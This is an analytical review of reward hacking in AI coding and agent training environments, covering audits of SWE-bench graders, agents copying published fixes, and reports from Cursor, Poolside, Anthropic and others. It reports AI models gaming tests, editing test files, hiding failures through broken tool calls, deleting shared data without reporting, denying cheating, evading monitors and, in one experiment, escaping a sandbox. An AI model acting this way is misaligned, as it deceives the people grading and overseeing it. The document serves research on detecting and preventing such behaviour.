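Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 of the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write incorrect patches that might pass each task's tests. In the first round, incorrect patches passed on 9 tasks. After two more rounds, in which the model could study its failed attempts, the total rose to 14 of 49, or 29%. The model calls cost about six dollars.

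Rajan did the study alone, and the sample covers only two of the benchmark's twelve code repositories. Even if the 49 tasks were a random sample, the true share could range from about 18% to 42%. Rajan treats the figure as a minimum, since a stronger attacker might exploit more tasks. But Rajan also counted every patch that passed the tests as an exploit, and passing doesn't show that a patch is wrong. If any of Claude's passing patches were correct, the count is too high.

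Rajan also tried R2E-Gym, a collection of more than 4,500 coding tasks for training agents. Of the 16 tasks that gave a usable result when tested with one wrong patch each, 4 accepted the patch.

To find out whether models benefit from weak tests, Rajan took the public results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and compared each one's pass rate on the 14 exploitable tasks with its pass rate on the other 35. The average gap was 25.64 percentage points. It fell to 14.14 points (95% confidence interval 11.80 to 16.48) when Rajan compared only tasks that developers had rated equally difficult.

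That interval is too narrow because it treats the 134 submissions as independent evidence, when all of them attempted the same 49 tasks. For a single submission that passes 70% of the tasks, chance alone gives the gap a margin of error of about 28 points either way. Averaging 134 independent gaps would shrink that margin to about 2.4 points, close to what Rajan reports. But if the 14 tasks are easier than their ratings suggest, every submission benefits, and collecting more submissions doesn't correct the error. Rajan interprets the gap as evidence that models produce wrong patches that pass, but correct fixes to easier bugs could produce the same gap.

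In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, looked for such patches in the transcripts of earlier tests. It used a language model to search for patches that passed but clearly wouldn't work as a real fix, and people confirmed each case. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks this way. In one, the bug made an internal check fail, and the model disabled the check. CAISI found no cases for the four other models, though it warns that its search may have missed some.

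These results are compatible with Rajan's because Rajan measured how many tasks a deliberate attacker can exploit, while CAISI measured how often models exploited tasks when asked to fix a bug. A policy in training may start out behaving like CAISI's models, but the reward reinforces any exploit the policy happens to find, so Rajan's number becomes more relevant as training continues.

CAISI also found a clearer case of a loose grader in CVE-Bench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In one task, the agent had to use a known software flaw to make a test server stop responding. GPT-4o instead sent the server endless random data until it was overwhelmed. The grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so the agent passed.

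### Correct fixes that the agent looked up

An agent can also submit a correct patch without working out the fix itself. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, of agents on SWE-bench Pro. This benchmark also uses real bugs that developers have already fixed. A model read 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 Max, without seeing whether each attempt had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. The agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of the transcripts and in the project's saved history in 9%. Among successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

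Cursor then deleted the project history and blocked internet access, except for downloads of software packages that the code needed. It repeated the tests on SWE-bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark:

| Model | Pro, open access | Pro, restricted | Multilingual, open access | Multilingual, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
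| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 79.2% | 71.6% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on either benchmark. On Multilingual, Composer fell from ninth to last of the 18 model settings Jain lists.

Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix and passed on about 55% of all the Pro tasks (63% of 87.1%), but its score fell only 14 points when it could no longer look fixes up. If the auditing model classified the transcripts correctly, Opus 4.8 could probably have solved about three quarters of the tasks where it retrieved the fix without doing so. The true share may be higher, because blocking the internet also removes ordinary documentation, which could account for some of the lost points.

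In training, however, even an unnecessary lookup earns the full reward. On bugs that the policy can't yet fix, only the rollouts that retrieve the answer succeed, so GRPO teaches the policy to look up answers rather than fix the bugs itself.

CAISI had found far less of this in its SWE-bench Verified tests. Agents could use the internet, but only o3 succeeded by reading a newer version of the code, and it did so on two of 498 tasks. Jain concludes that newer models do it much more, though recent GPT models showed smaller gaps than Opus 4.8. Agents also made more attempts to cheat when Cursor's prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

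The tests graded these patches correctly, so stricter tests wouldn't help. A general penalty for searching would be too prescriptive, because a programmer at work should look for an existing fix before writing a new one. Cursor's restrictions remove the answer from the environment and leave the agent free to choose its method, but they also remove useful sources. Jain prefers tests based on private code, where the agent can search normally because the fix isn't public.

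### Correct patches that fail the tests

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after its own audit. According to Epoch AI and the news site The Decoder, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, out of 500 in the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and the other 362 may contain more. Rajan cites the result as 59.4% of failed tasks having flawed tests, which is easy to mistake for a share of the whole benchmark.

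Starting with the problems that models often fail is efficient, because a test that rejects correct work lowers the pass rate. But it can miss over-prescription. If the tests accept the usual fix but reject an equally good but unusual one, most attempts still pass, so the pass rate doesn't reveal the fault. To find these cases, an auditor would have to read the failed attempts on problems that models usually solve.

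OpenAI's 59.4% can't be combined with Rajan's 29%, because OpenAI selected difficult problems and looked for the opposite error. Both errors can also occur in the same task. For example, a test might require an error message that isn't in the bug report, while no test checks whether the program calculates the right result.

False rejections can encourage hacking. Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts to fix a bug. Fifteen fix it correctly, but the tests reject them because they lack the expected error message. The last attempt hard-codes that message and passes without fixing the bug. GRPO then reinforces the hard-coded attempt and discourages the fifteen correct fixes.

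### When a repair adds the opposite error

The obvious way to fix a loose grader is to add tests, and Rajan tried this on 11 tasks from the audit. A language model wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, and a model judge read each test and decided whether it would catch the patch. According to the judge, the new tests fixed 10 of the 11 tasks.

Rajan then ran 8 of the 24 tests that the judge had approved. One worked as intended, one couldn't be run in the project's test file, and the other six failed on the developers' correct fix. For example, one expected the function escape() to turn HTML codes back into ordinary characters, the opposite of what it does. Another imported part of the program incorrectly. The judge had identified what these six tests were meant to check but didn't detect that they were broken.

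In the next version, the software ran every new test on the correct fix before the judge saw it. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (62%) failed. When the software discarded these and requested replacements, it repaired 9 of the 11 tasks. Rajan estimates that it would have repaired only 3 without replacements.

Checking a new test against one known solution is easy but can miss flaws. A test that calls a function by the name used in the developers' fix would accept that fix but reject a correct patch that solves the problem elsewhere in the code. As with rubric criteria, a designer should try each new test on several correct solutions.

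Rajan's nine repairs also depend on the judge to decide whether the new tests would catch the wrong patch. The software ran those tests on the correct fix. Running them on the wrong patch too would have been more reliable than relying on the judge. Rajan hasn't trained a policy on the repaired tasks and doesn't claim that they produce better models.

The same uncertainty affects other attempts to strengthen tests. Rajan cites SWE-ABS, whose stronger tests rejected 19.71% of the agents' patches that had passed the original tests. All of those rejected patches were wrong if the new tests are right, but the true share is lower if some of the new tests are too strict.

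### What passing tests leave out

Good software also needs qualities that tests rarely measure. In August 2025, METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, compared test results with manual review. It gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much weaker model than those available now. The projects' developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per issue.

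The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions, one per issue, and asked whether a maintainer could accept each one without substantial extra work. None met that standard. The reviewers sorted the problems into five types:

| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
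| Agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or incorrect | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The developers' tests were good at detecting the first problem and revealed almost nothing about the other four. Their error rates therefore depend on what counts as good work:

| Definition of good work | Good submissions rejected | Bad submissions accepted |
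|---|---|---|
| The main function works | 0 of 3 | 1 of 12 |
| A maintainer could accept it as it is | No good submissions | 4 of 15 |

The tests made one mistake in 15 under the first definition, but all four submissions they accepted were bad under the second. A designer who rewards only passing tests is using the first definition, even if the instructions ask for documentation and readable code.

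These numbers are too small to give reliable rates. METR's staff judged the submissions, rather than the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards. The agent was also basic, and METR thought better instructions might close part of the gap. The reviewers estimated that submissions that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average, so they were still useful starting points.

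METR suggests that model judges might provide a reward for the qualities that tests miss, if they work well enough on subjective tasks. Replacing the tests with a judge would cover more qualities but lead to more grading mistakes, like those the medical judges made with their rubrics. A designer could keep the tests for what the program does and use the judge only for documentation and readability, which running the code can't check.

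### Finding cheating without running the answer

An auditor can't test an invoice memo by running it, and so needs another way to recognize hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tried three methods on programming problems where agents could easily cheat: a model judge, extra tests that the agent never saw, and a check for edited test files. The results were compared with human review. The judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and the extra tests added very little.

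This seems compatible with Rajan's finding that a judge approved broken tests, because recognizing that an agent has copied the expected answers into its program is easier than predicting how unfamiliar code will run. For the memo, a judge could probably recognize that an agent had copied its findings from another file, but it would have more trouble deciding whether a contract supports a dispute.

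Asking the agent whether it cheated is less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Auditors can also plant a loophole whose use a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for Terminal Bench, a set of coding and command-line tasks, because human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable. For the memo, an auditor might put a forged list of disputes, including one with a made-up supplier, in a folder the agent has no reason to open. If that supplier appears in the memo, the agent copied the list. A planted loophole shows clearly whether the agent took that kind of shortcut, but it can't show how often the agent takes others.

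Failed attempts to cheat are also informative. CAISI found that all five models it examined on SWE-bench Verified had sometimes edited the test files. The edits didn't work because the grader restored the original files before scoring. An audit that counted only successful cheating would have missed these attempts, and if a designer later forgot to restore the files, the same edits could work.

### Cheating rates for finished models

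In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often agents cheat. It lists the share of runs with cheating for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each version five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

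| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates for Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, and the others from Gray Swan's own page.

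Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes both fooling a grader and crossing a boundary that the agent shouldn't cross. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. An average cheating rate doesn't show where the cheating happens. A rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

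The rates describe finished models, so they don't show which reward design produced them. OpenAI may have used graders that were harder to fool, penalized cheating more heavily, or corrected the behavior in later training. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. The rates of Google's three models differ so widely that the developer alone explains little. To show that a reward design caused a low rate, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model with different rewards and test both on the same scenarios.

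## What environment builders report

### What eighteen builders want from a grader

Most companies keep the design of their training graders private. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, newer AI labs and frontier labs, nine by call and nine in writing.

The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. One called this soundness, meaning that a high reward must show that the policy really solved the task. In an audit, this corresponds to a low false acceptance rate. A researcher at a newer lab said that a policy might get around a coding task by searching for a published solution or by opening later versions of the code that already contain the fix. Builders rarely get a grader right on the first attempt, and one founder said that checking it takes "many many iterations".

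A researcher also complained that many programs can pass the same unit tests even though some are better designed than others. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that code that passed the tests still needed more work before it could be accepted. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* makes the same criticism of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, which check whether code works but not how good it is.

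When a reliable grader is hard to build, a lab can train the agent to imitate good examples instead. One interviewee pointed out that imitation needs only one good rollout, while reinforcement learning needs several with different scores. For the invoice memo, an expert could correct one of the agent's drafts, and the corrected draft would serve as the example. The agent then has no grader to fool, but it learns to copy that expert's method.

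### Tasks that are too hard

Several interviewees wanted the policy to succeed on at least 2–3% of its attempts at a task, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. If every rollout fails, GRPO learns nothing, and the task may be impossible. The table shows the chance that a group contains at least one success:

| Success rate | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 27% | 47% |
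| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% | More than 99% |

A builder can still use a task that the policy always fails if somebody has completed it without seeing the solution (a *blind solve*), which proves that the task is possible. One person suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the hardest become learnable as the policy improves. Builders might drop a task once the policy succeeds in about 70% of its attempts.

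A blind solve can also reveal an over-prescribed reward, although the interviewees didn't mention this use. If an accountant writes a good memo about the twenty invoices and the grader rejects it, the grader is probably too strict.

The only successful rollout in a group may also be a hack, which GRPO would reinforce strongly. Someone therefore needs to read the successful rollouts on hard tasks, which takes little time because there are few of them.

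### What the interviews don't establish

The interviewees were anonymous, and many of them sell environments or build them for their employer. A founder who says that quality is scarce and hard to maintain has a commercial interest in that claim. Barber and Denain don't count how many people held each view, and nobody compared models trained on good tasks with models trained on bad ones. The interviews show what builders worry about but not which of their methods work. They also contain almost nothing about intermediate rewards.

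Some of the answers may be out of date. Barber and Denain wrote that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year. By September 2026, MIRI considered the evidence mixed on whether more capable models hack more often, but reported that these models' hacks were more sophisticated.

The interviewees' main operational problem was making more tasks without losing quality. One researcher asked how a lab can be sure its contractors check their work and aren't just using language models. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost about $20,000.

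### A few expensive tasks or many cheap ones

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu of Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, argue that labs should spend more on each task. A lab with a fixed budget can buy a few carefully made tasks or generate many cheap ones, which tend to be less varied and have weaker graders. The lab also pays for the computing power a model uses to attempt each task, so a bad task wastes more than its purchase price.

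Their estimate values computing power at $15 per million tokens, the price at which xAI sold output from its Grok 4 model. They expected an attempt to take about 500,000 tokens within a year, up from about 100,000. With 64 rollouts, one task would then cost

500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per training run

They assume that a lab uses each task five times, which brings the total to $2,400. The result depends heavily on the inputs:

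| Tokens per attempt | Rollouts | Cost per run | Cost of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 64 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 | 64 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 | 16 | $120 | $600 |

Erdil and colleagues attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper reports 16 rollouts per question. Using 16 instead would cut Erdil and colleagues' estimate by three quarters.

They then argue that a lab shouldn't spend $2,400 on running a task that cost only $100 to make. This makes sense if a model learns much more from a better task, but they don't measure how much more. A lab would need to know whether one $2,000 task improves a model more than ten $200 tasks. Mechanize also benefits if labs accept the argument, and the post ends by advertising jobs. Mechanize predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, which was more than most of the prices that Barber and Denain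 heard about six months later.

Cursor relied more on quantity, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for the previous version, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests provide the reward, so nobody has to write a new grader.

Cursor reports that this led to unexpected hacks. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor found both hacks using agents that monitor training. These cases support Mechanize's warning about generated tasks, but tasks made from real bugs have leaked their answers too.

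### A suspicious weekend at Poolside

Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe one such leak at Poolside, another company that trains coding models. Over a weekend, the score of one training run on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20%, to about 64%. (They don't say whether they mean 20 percentage points.) That would have put the model first in the benchmark's ranking, above much larger models. The team suspected a hack because the model's scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped.

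The agents were finding the developers' fix in the project's saved history. When the team removed one source of answers, agents looked for another:

| Source of the answer | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Later versions in the saved history | Remove history outside the current branch | Agents looked for the project on GitHub |
| The project's public page on GitHub | Block GitHub | Effective for tasks made from public projects, but some set-up and grading software also needed GitHub |
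| Web archives, package registries and other sites | Tell the agent not to copy solutions or use hints for the task | Less cheating, but some remained |

Some attempts at copying failed, and one case was hard to classify. An agent working on a graphics task found a similar program on its author's website and used it for inspiration. Adams and colleagues didn't want to treat this as cheating, because good programmers also adapt solutions to related problems.

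They conclude that rewarding only the outcome is no longer enough and that developers must also consider how the agent reached it. Developers can do this without prescribing the steps. For example, a designer can forbid copying the published answer but let the agent fix the bug in any other way. Penalizing copying is also fairer if the agent was told the rule, because it can't then have misunderstood the task.

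The evidence that the instruction works is weak. Poolside gives no figures for the reduction, and one of Prime Intellect's prompt instructions made hacking start sooner. Poolside's instruction named the forbidden behavior directly, which may have helped. Poolside is also building model judges to detect copying, but these catch only the kinds of hack it already knows about, so it plans to keep reading samples of the agents' work.

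The weekend jump occurred on a benchmark, so it doesn't show what the policy had learned from the training reward. The policy might have learned to search old code during similar training tasks, or it might have become better at using the terminal and found the leak as a result. Either way, comparing the result with other benchmarks revealed a problem that wouldn't have been visible from the score alone.

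### Undoing three days of training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes hacking that staff noticed in Claude Mythos Preview's writing. During training in February 2026, they saw the model address notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic attributes this to other environments whose prompts did mention one. The model also kept adding disclaimers to raise its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty.

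Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version of the model from before it learned these habits, and changed the environments. If it had fixed the reward without going back, further training would have had to remove the habits. Anthropic doesn't report how well the changes worked.

The medical rubrics had a similar effect, making safety disclaimers much more common during training. For the invoice memo, a reward for admitting uncertainty could lead the agent to hedge every finding, even an obvious duplicate delivery. The designer could reward uncertainty only on disputes that are actually uncertain, but the grader would then need a way to identify them.

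By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private chain of thought, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April, the company stopped changing its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review.

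During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The reasons included broken tasks and configuration errors as well as reward hacking, so the figure doesn't measure reward hacking alone. It may also be too low, because Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training longer.

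After the security incidents of July 2026, Anthropic added a live monitor to its riskier training environments. It modified the monitor so that training wouldn't teach the model to evade it, but doesn't describe the changes. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, policies did learn to evade detectors that affected the reward.

### What eighty faulty environments taught

Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real environments that models had already hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, this model escaped its test environment and attacked other systems. It was willing to alter its own reward function and give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, it behaved worse than it had before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

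The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training changed the model. But Anthropic's post doesn't describe training a model on repaired versions of the same 80 environments, a comparison that would have shown how much of the change came from the faults. The experiment also used only environments known to be hackable, whereas a normal training run mixes them with many sound ones.

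*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a different result. Kimi and GPT-OSS models trained to exploit faulty environments also cheated in new situations, including a chess test, but the researchers found almost no other misbehavior. Both experiments suggest that rewarded cheating spreads to similar tasks, but their results differ on whether it leads to more dangerous behavior. The different models, environments and tests could all contribute to this difference.

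Anthropic had suggested that faulty training environments partly caused the July incidents, in which its models attacked real systems during security tests. It later investigated why the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and found no single cause. The tendency appeared in training rollouts but didn't increase during training, so the environments probably weren't rewarding it directly. This makes faulty environments a weaker explanation for that tendency, though they may still have made the models more reckless.

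### Asking experts to break the grader

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tries to find faults before training. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Teo, Jha and colleagues describe environments that often combine three kinds of grader. Tests check whether the code is correct, rubrics assess its quality and approach, and an agent with a web browser tries out the finished product.

Human experts then look for ways to get a high score without doing the task, a process Cognition calls *reward hardening*. After several rounds, the experts had found many gaps in the tests, and the graders accepted much less bad work. Teo and colleagues describe these results as early and say more research is needed. They give no error rates, so readers can't tell how much the process helped or whether the hardened graders also rejected more good work. Such rejections are a real possibility, since most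 of the first tests that Rajan checked after a similar repair failed on the correct solution.

Cognition used the new environments only on a small scale for SWE-1.5. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that it then trained SWE-1.6 from the same base model with about a hundred times as much computing power. An early version scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, but it also had new problems. It reasoned in loops, checked its work too often and took many turns.

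The agent had also learned to search with terminal commands instead of the tools Cognition provided. Terminal commands are more flexible and helped it finish faster, but they made its work harder to follow, and users had to approve a command every 10 or 20 seconds. If a grader measures only the finished code, this extra work doesn't affect the reward. Requiring the agent to use the provided tools would be over-prescriptive if it worked alone, but reasonable when a person has to approve every command.

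Cognition and its partner Applied Compute included the user's time in the reward for SWE-check, a model that looks for bugs in code changes. Applied Compute says that the reward based its penalty for delays on data about when Cognition's own staff gave up waiting. The designers therefore didn't have to guess what delay was reasonable, whereas the participants in the study of reward designers had mostly guessed.

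The companies also wanted few false alarms. The share of warnings that are correct is measured across many code changes, but training needs a score for each change. Cognition says it developed a way to convert its overall measure into a reward for each sample. It expects further work to narrow the remaining gap with leading models on unfamiliar kinds of data. The final design also depended on repeated use by staff, so its success can't be credited to this method alone.

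### Training on what users do

Cursor goes further and uses its customers' behavior as a reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version of its Composer model, records how users respond, converts the responses into rewards and updates the model. It can release the new version after checking it on a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours.

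In an A/B test, where different users receive different versions, edits by the updated Composer 1.5 stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. The changes are small, but they come from people doing real work. These measures are still proxies for quality, since a user might keep an edit without noticing that it is faulty.

Composer also found loopholes in this system. It learned to send a broken tool call when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor had been discarding rollouts with invalid tool calls, so the model avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those rollouts and counting them as failures.

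Such a loophole can arise from the way GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose one of four rollouts succeeds and three fail. The failures each get an advantage of −0.58. If the software discards two of them because they contain a broken call, the remaining failure gets −1 and the discarded two get no penalty. Training then discourages only the failure without a broken call. Discarding rollouts flagged for cheating may create the same incentive, because a policy that is likely to fail could benefit from being caught.

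In the second loophole, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user for clarification. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less often and changed the reward, which stabilized the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues still wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was unclear, so a penalty for every question would have been over-prescriptive.

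They argue that real users make hacking harder to hide, because users complain when a model doesn't do its job. The argument is more convincing for a broken tool call than for an invented charge in an invoice memo, which a busy finance director might believe.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 also received written corrections. When the model made a wrong tool call, the team added text suggesting better tools and used the corrected output to teach the model. This corrects the step that went wrong without adding a bonus that the policy could collect repeatedly. It can still favor one approach too strongly if other tools would also work well.

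### When the software fails

A bad reward can also come from a technical fault. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to paint watercolors by writing code. When the program that displayed the painting timed out, or the grader was unavailable, the software gave the painting a score of zero, so the model lost reward for faults it hadn't caused. The developer changed the software to return no score in these cases and left those attempts out of the training group.

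This is the opposite of Cursor's repair, but the two are compatible. Discarding a rollout is safe when the agent can't cause the failure. If the agent can cause it, as Composer could by sending a broken call, discarding the rollout gives the agent a way to avoid a bad score. A designer may not always know which case applies. For example, an agent might learn to write paintings so complicated that the display program times out.

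The Agentic AI Foundation also describes a task in which a model had to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Checks on the drawing's structure rewarded shapes that looked like a bicycle even though the model hadn't learned to draw the pelican. The developers added a judge to score the picture itself, but the scores gave this model too little useful signal.

### Gains from a simulated help desk

Most of these accounts describe repairs without measuring how much the repaired reward improved the model. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) does report a measured gain. The paper comes from Surge AI, which sells training data and environments. Its environment simulates customer support at an online seller of computer parts, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. The agent might have to decide whether a customer qualifies for a refund, or find out why the parts of a computer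 don't fit together.

Experts wrote each task and its rubric. A model judge checks the agent's final response, and the reward is the fraction of criteria it meets. A task passes the main test only if the response meets every criterion.

The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a large open model, once through 1,000 tasks using GRPO with 16 rollouts per task. They then tested it on 150 other tasks from the same environment and on tests made by other groups:

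| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks in the same environment | 25.37% | 36.76% |
| Several tool calls at once (BFCL Parallel) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Customer service in a different shop (τ²-Bench Retail) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Long tasks across 32 applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The first gain was measured on 150 tasks, so its margin of error would be about 10 points either way if the two results were independent. It is probably smaller because both versions attempted the same tasks. Toolathlon is the best check on whether the model just learned to score well with the judge, because it scores what the agent did in the software. The number of its 108 tasks that the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19.

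Mehta and colleagues attribute the improvement to their varied, realistic tasks and expert rubrics. They didn't train a second model on simpler tasks or cheaper rubrics for comparison, which they leave to future work. So the results show that the training helped, but not which part mattered or whether handmade tasks were worth their cost. They also don't report how often the judge agreed with human experts.

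The reward could still be too loose, because the agent can process returns and update support tickets but the judge reads only its final response. If the judge can't see the database, an agent might say it processed a refund when it hadn't. The reward could also be too strict, because the researchers praise the trained model for following the intended order of operations. Some of that order is necessary, since the agent has to find a fault before recommending a repair, but the rest may only reflect how the person who wrote the task would have worked.

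### Agents that stop too soon

Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes a different problem that came up in training and testing coding and office agents. In its reasoning, the agent guesses which tests the grader will run. It then writes a few easy tests, passes them and stops, although the program still fails on unusual inputs. In office work, the agent guesses the least the user will accept and delivers that. An invoice agent might find one obvious duplicate, decide that the grader won't expect more, and leave the other invoices unchecked.

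Fu doesn't call this reward hacking, because the agent doesn't tamper with anything or exploit a specific fault. But the agent still earns a high reward without doing the work well, which fits the broader meaning of the term. The distinction matters mainly for detection, since a monitor that looks for edited tests or copied answers won't flag this behavior.

Fu's explanation is that training teaches models to think about the grader and aim for what they expect it to reward. In one OpenAI experiment that Fu cites, training on ordinary skills made the model more likely to mention that it might be under evaluation, from 2% of alignment tests to 20.6%. But it never mentioned this on tests of ability, before or after the training, and those tests are more like the coding tasks where Fu's agents stop early.

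Fu also describes a coding agent that couldn't reproduce a reported bug because the software already contained the fix. The agent concluded that it was probably taking a test and searched for the published solution. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes recognize a fake environment, so builders should imitate a real user's computer as closely as possible.

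A simpler explanation for early stopping is that the reward depends only on a shallow set of tests. Work beyond those tests then adds no reward, so a policy can learn to stop without reasoning about the grader. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by training some copies of the agent to expect a strict grader and others a lenient one, as in the contrasting-beliefs method, and comparing when they stop.

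Fu reports that forcing the agent to continue, or giving it better examples to imitate, improves the results considerably, but gives no measurements. Forcing agents to continue may also encourage cheating, since agents in Cursor's benchmark audit made more attempts to cheat when the prompt told them to keep working. SWE-1.6 had the opposite problem from Fu's agents and checked its work too much. A general bonus for longer work would therefore help some agents and make others worse.

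### Where the builders agree

The table sorts the main advice by how many builders give it and whether an experiment supports it.

| Advice | Builders who report it | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Try to fool the grader, repair it and try again | Barber and Denain's interviewees, Cognition | Partial: attacking and repairing rubrics before training improved most test results |
| Read what the agent did as well as its score | Poolside, Cursor, Anthropic, the OpenEnv developers | Partial: an agent reading training logs located known hacks to within about 20 steps |
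| Make sure the policy can solve the task honestly | Interviewees, Anthropic | Good: Wong and colleagues' policies hacked less on easier problems |
| Remove published answers from the environment | Interviewees, Poolside, Cursor | Good for testing: scores fell when agents lost access to the answers |
| Grade code quality as well as correctness | Interviewees, Cognition | Partial: METR found that working code often needed more work, but didn't train a model |
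| Spend thousands of dollars on each task | Mechanize | None |
| Count failures that the agent can cause | Cursor | None beyond Cursor's own repair |
| Force agents to keep working | Fu | None |

Agreement between builders is weaker evidence than it looks because they read one another's posts, hire from the same companies and buy from the same suppliers. Barber and Denain, for example, repeat Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task. The advice about leaked answers is the most convincing because Poolside and Cursor each found specific cases in their own records, and other people can check the benchmarks.

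Builders report more problems with loose graders than with tight ones. When a policy finds a loophole, its score can rise suddenly, or it may write strange comments or make fewer edits. When a grader rejects an unusual but good solution, the policy stops trying that method, and the training records may look normal. The small number of reports about over-prescribed rewards therefore doesn't show that such rewards are rare. Builders could find more of them by running blind solves on ordinary tasks as well as on tasks the policy always fails.
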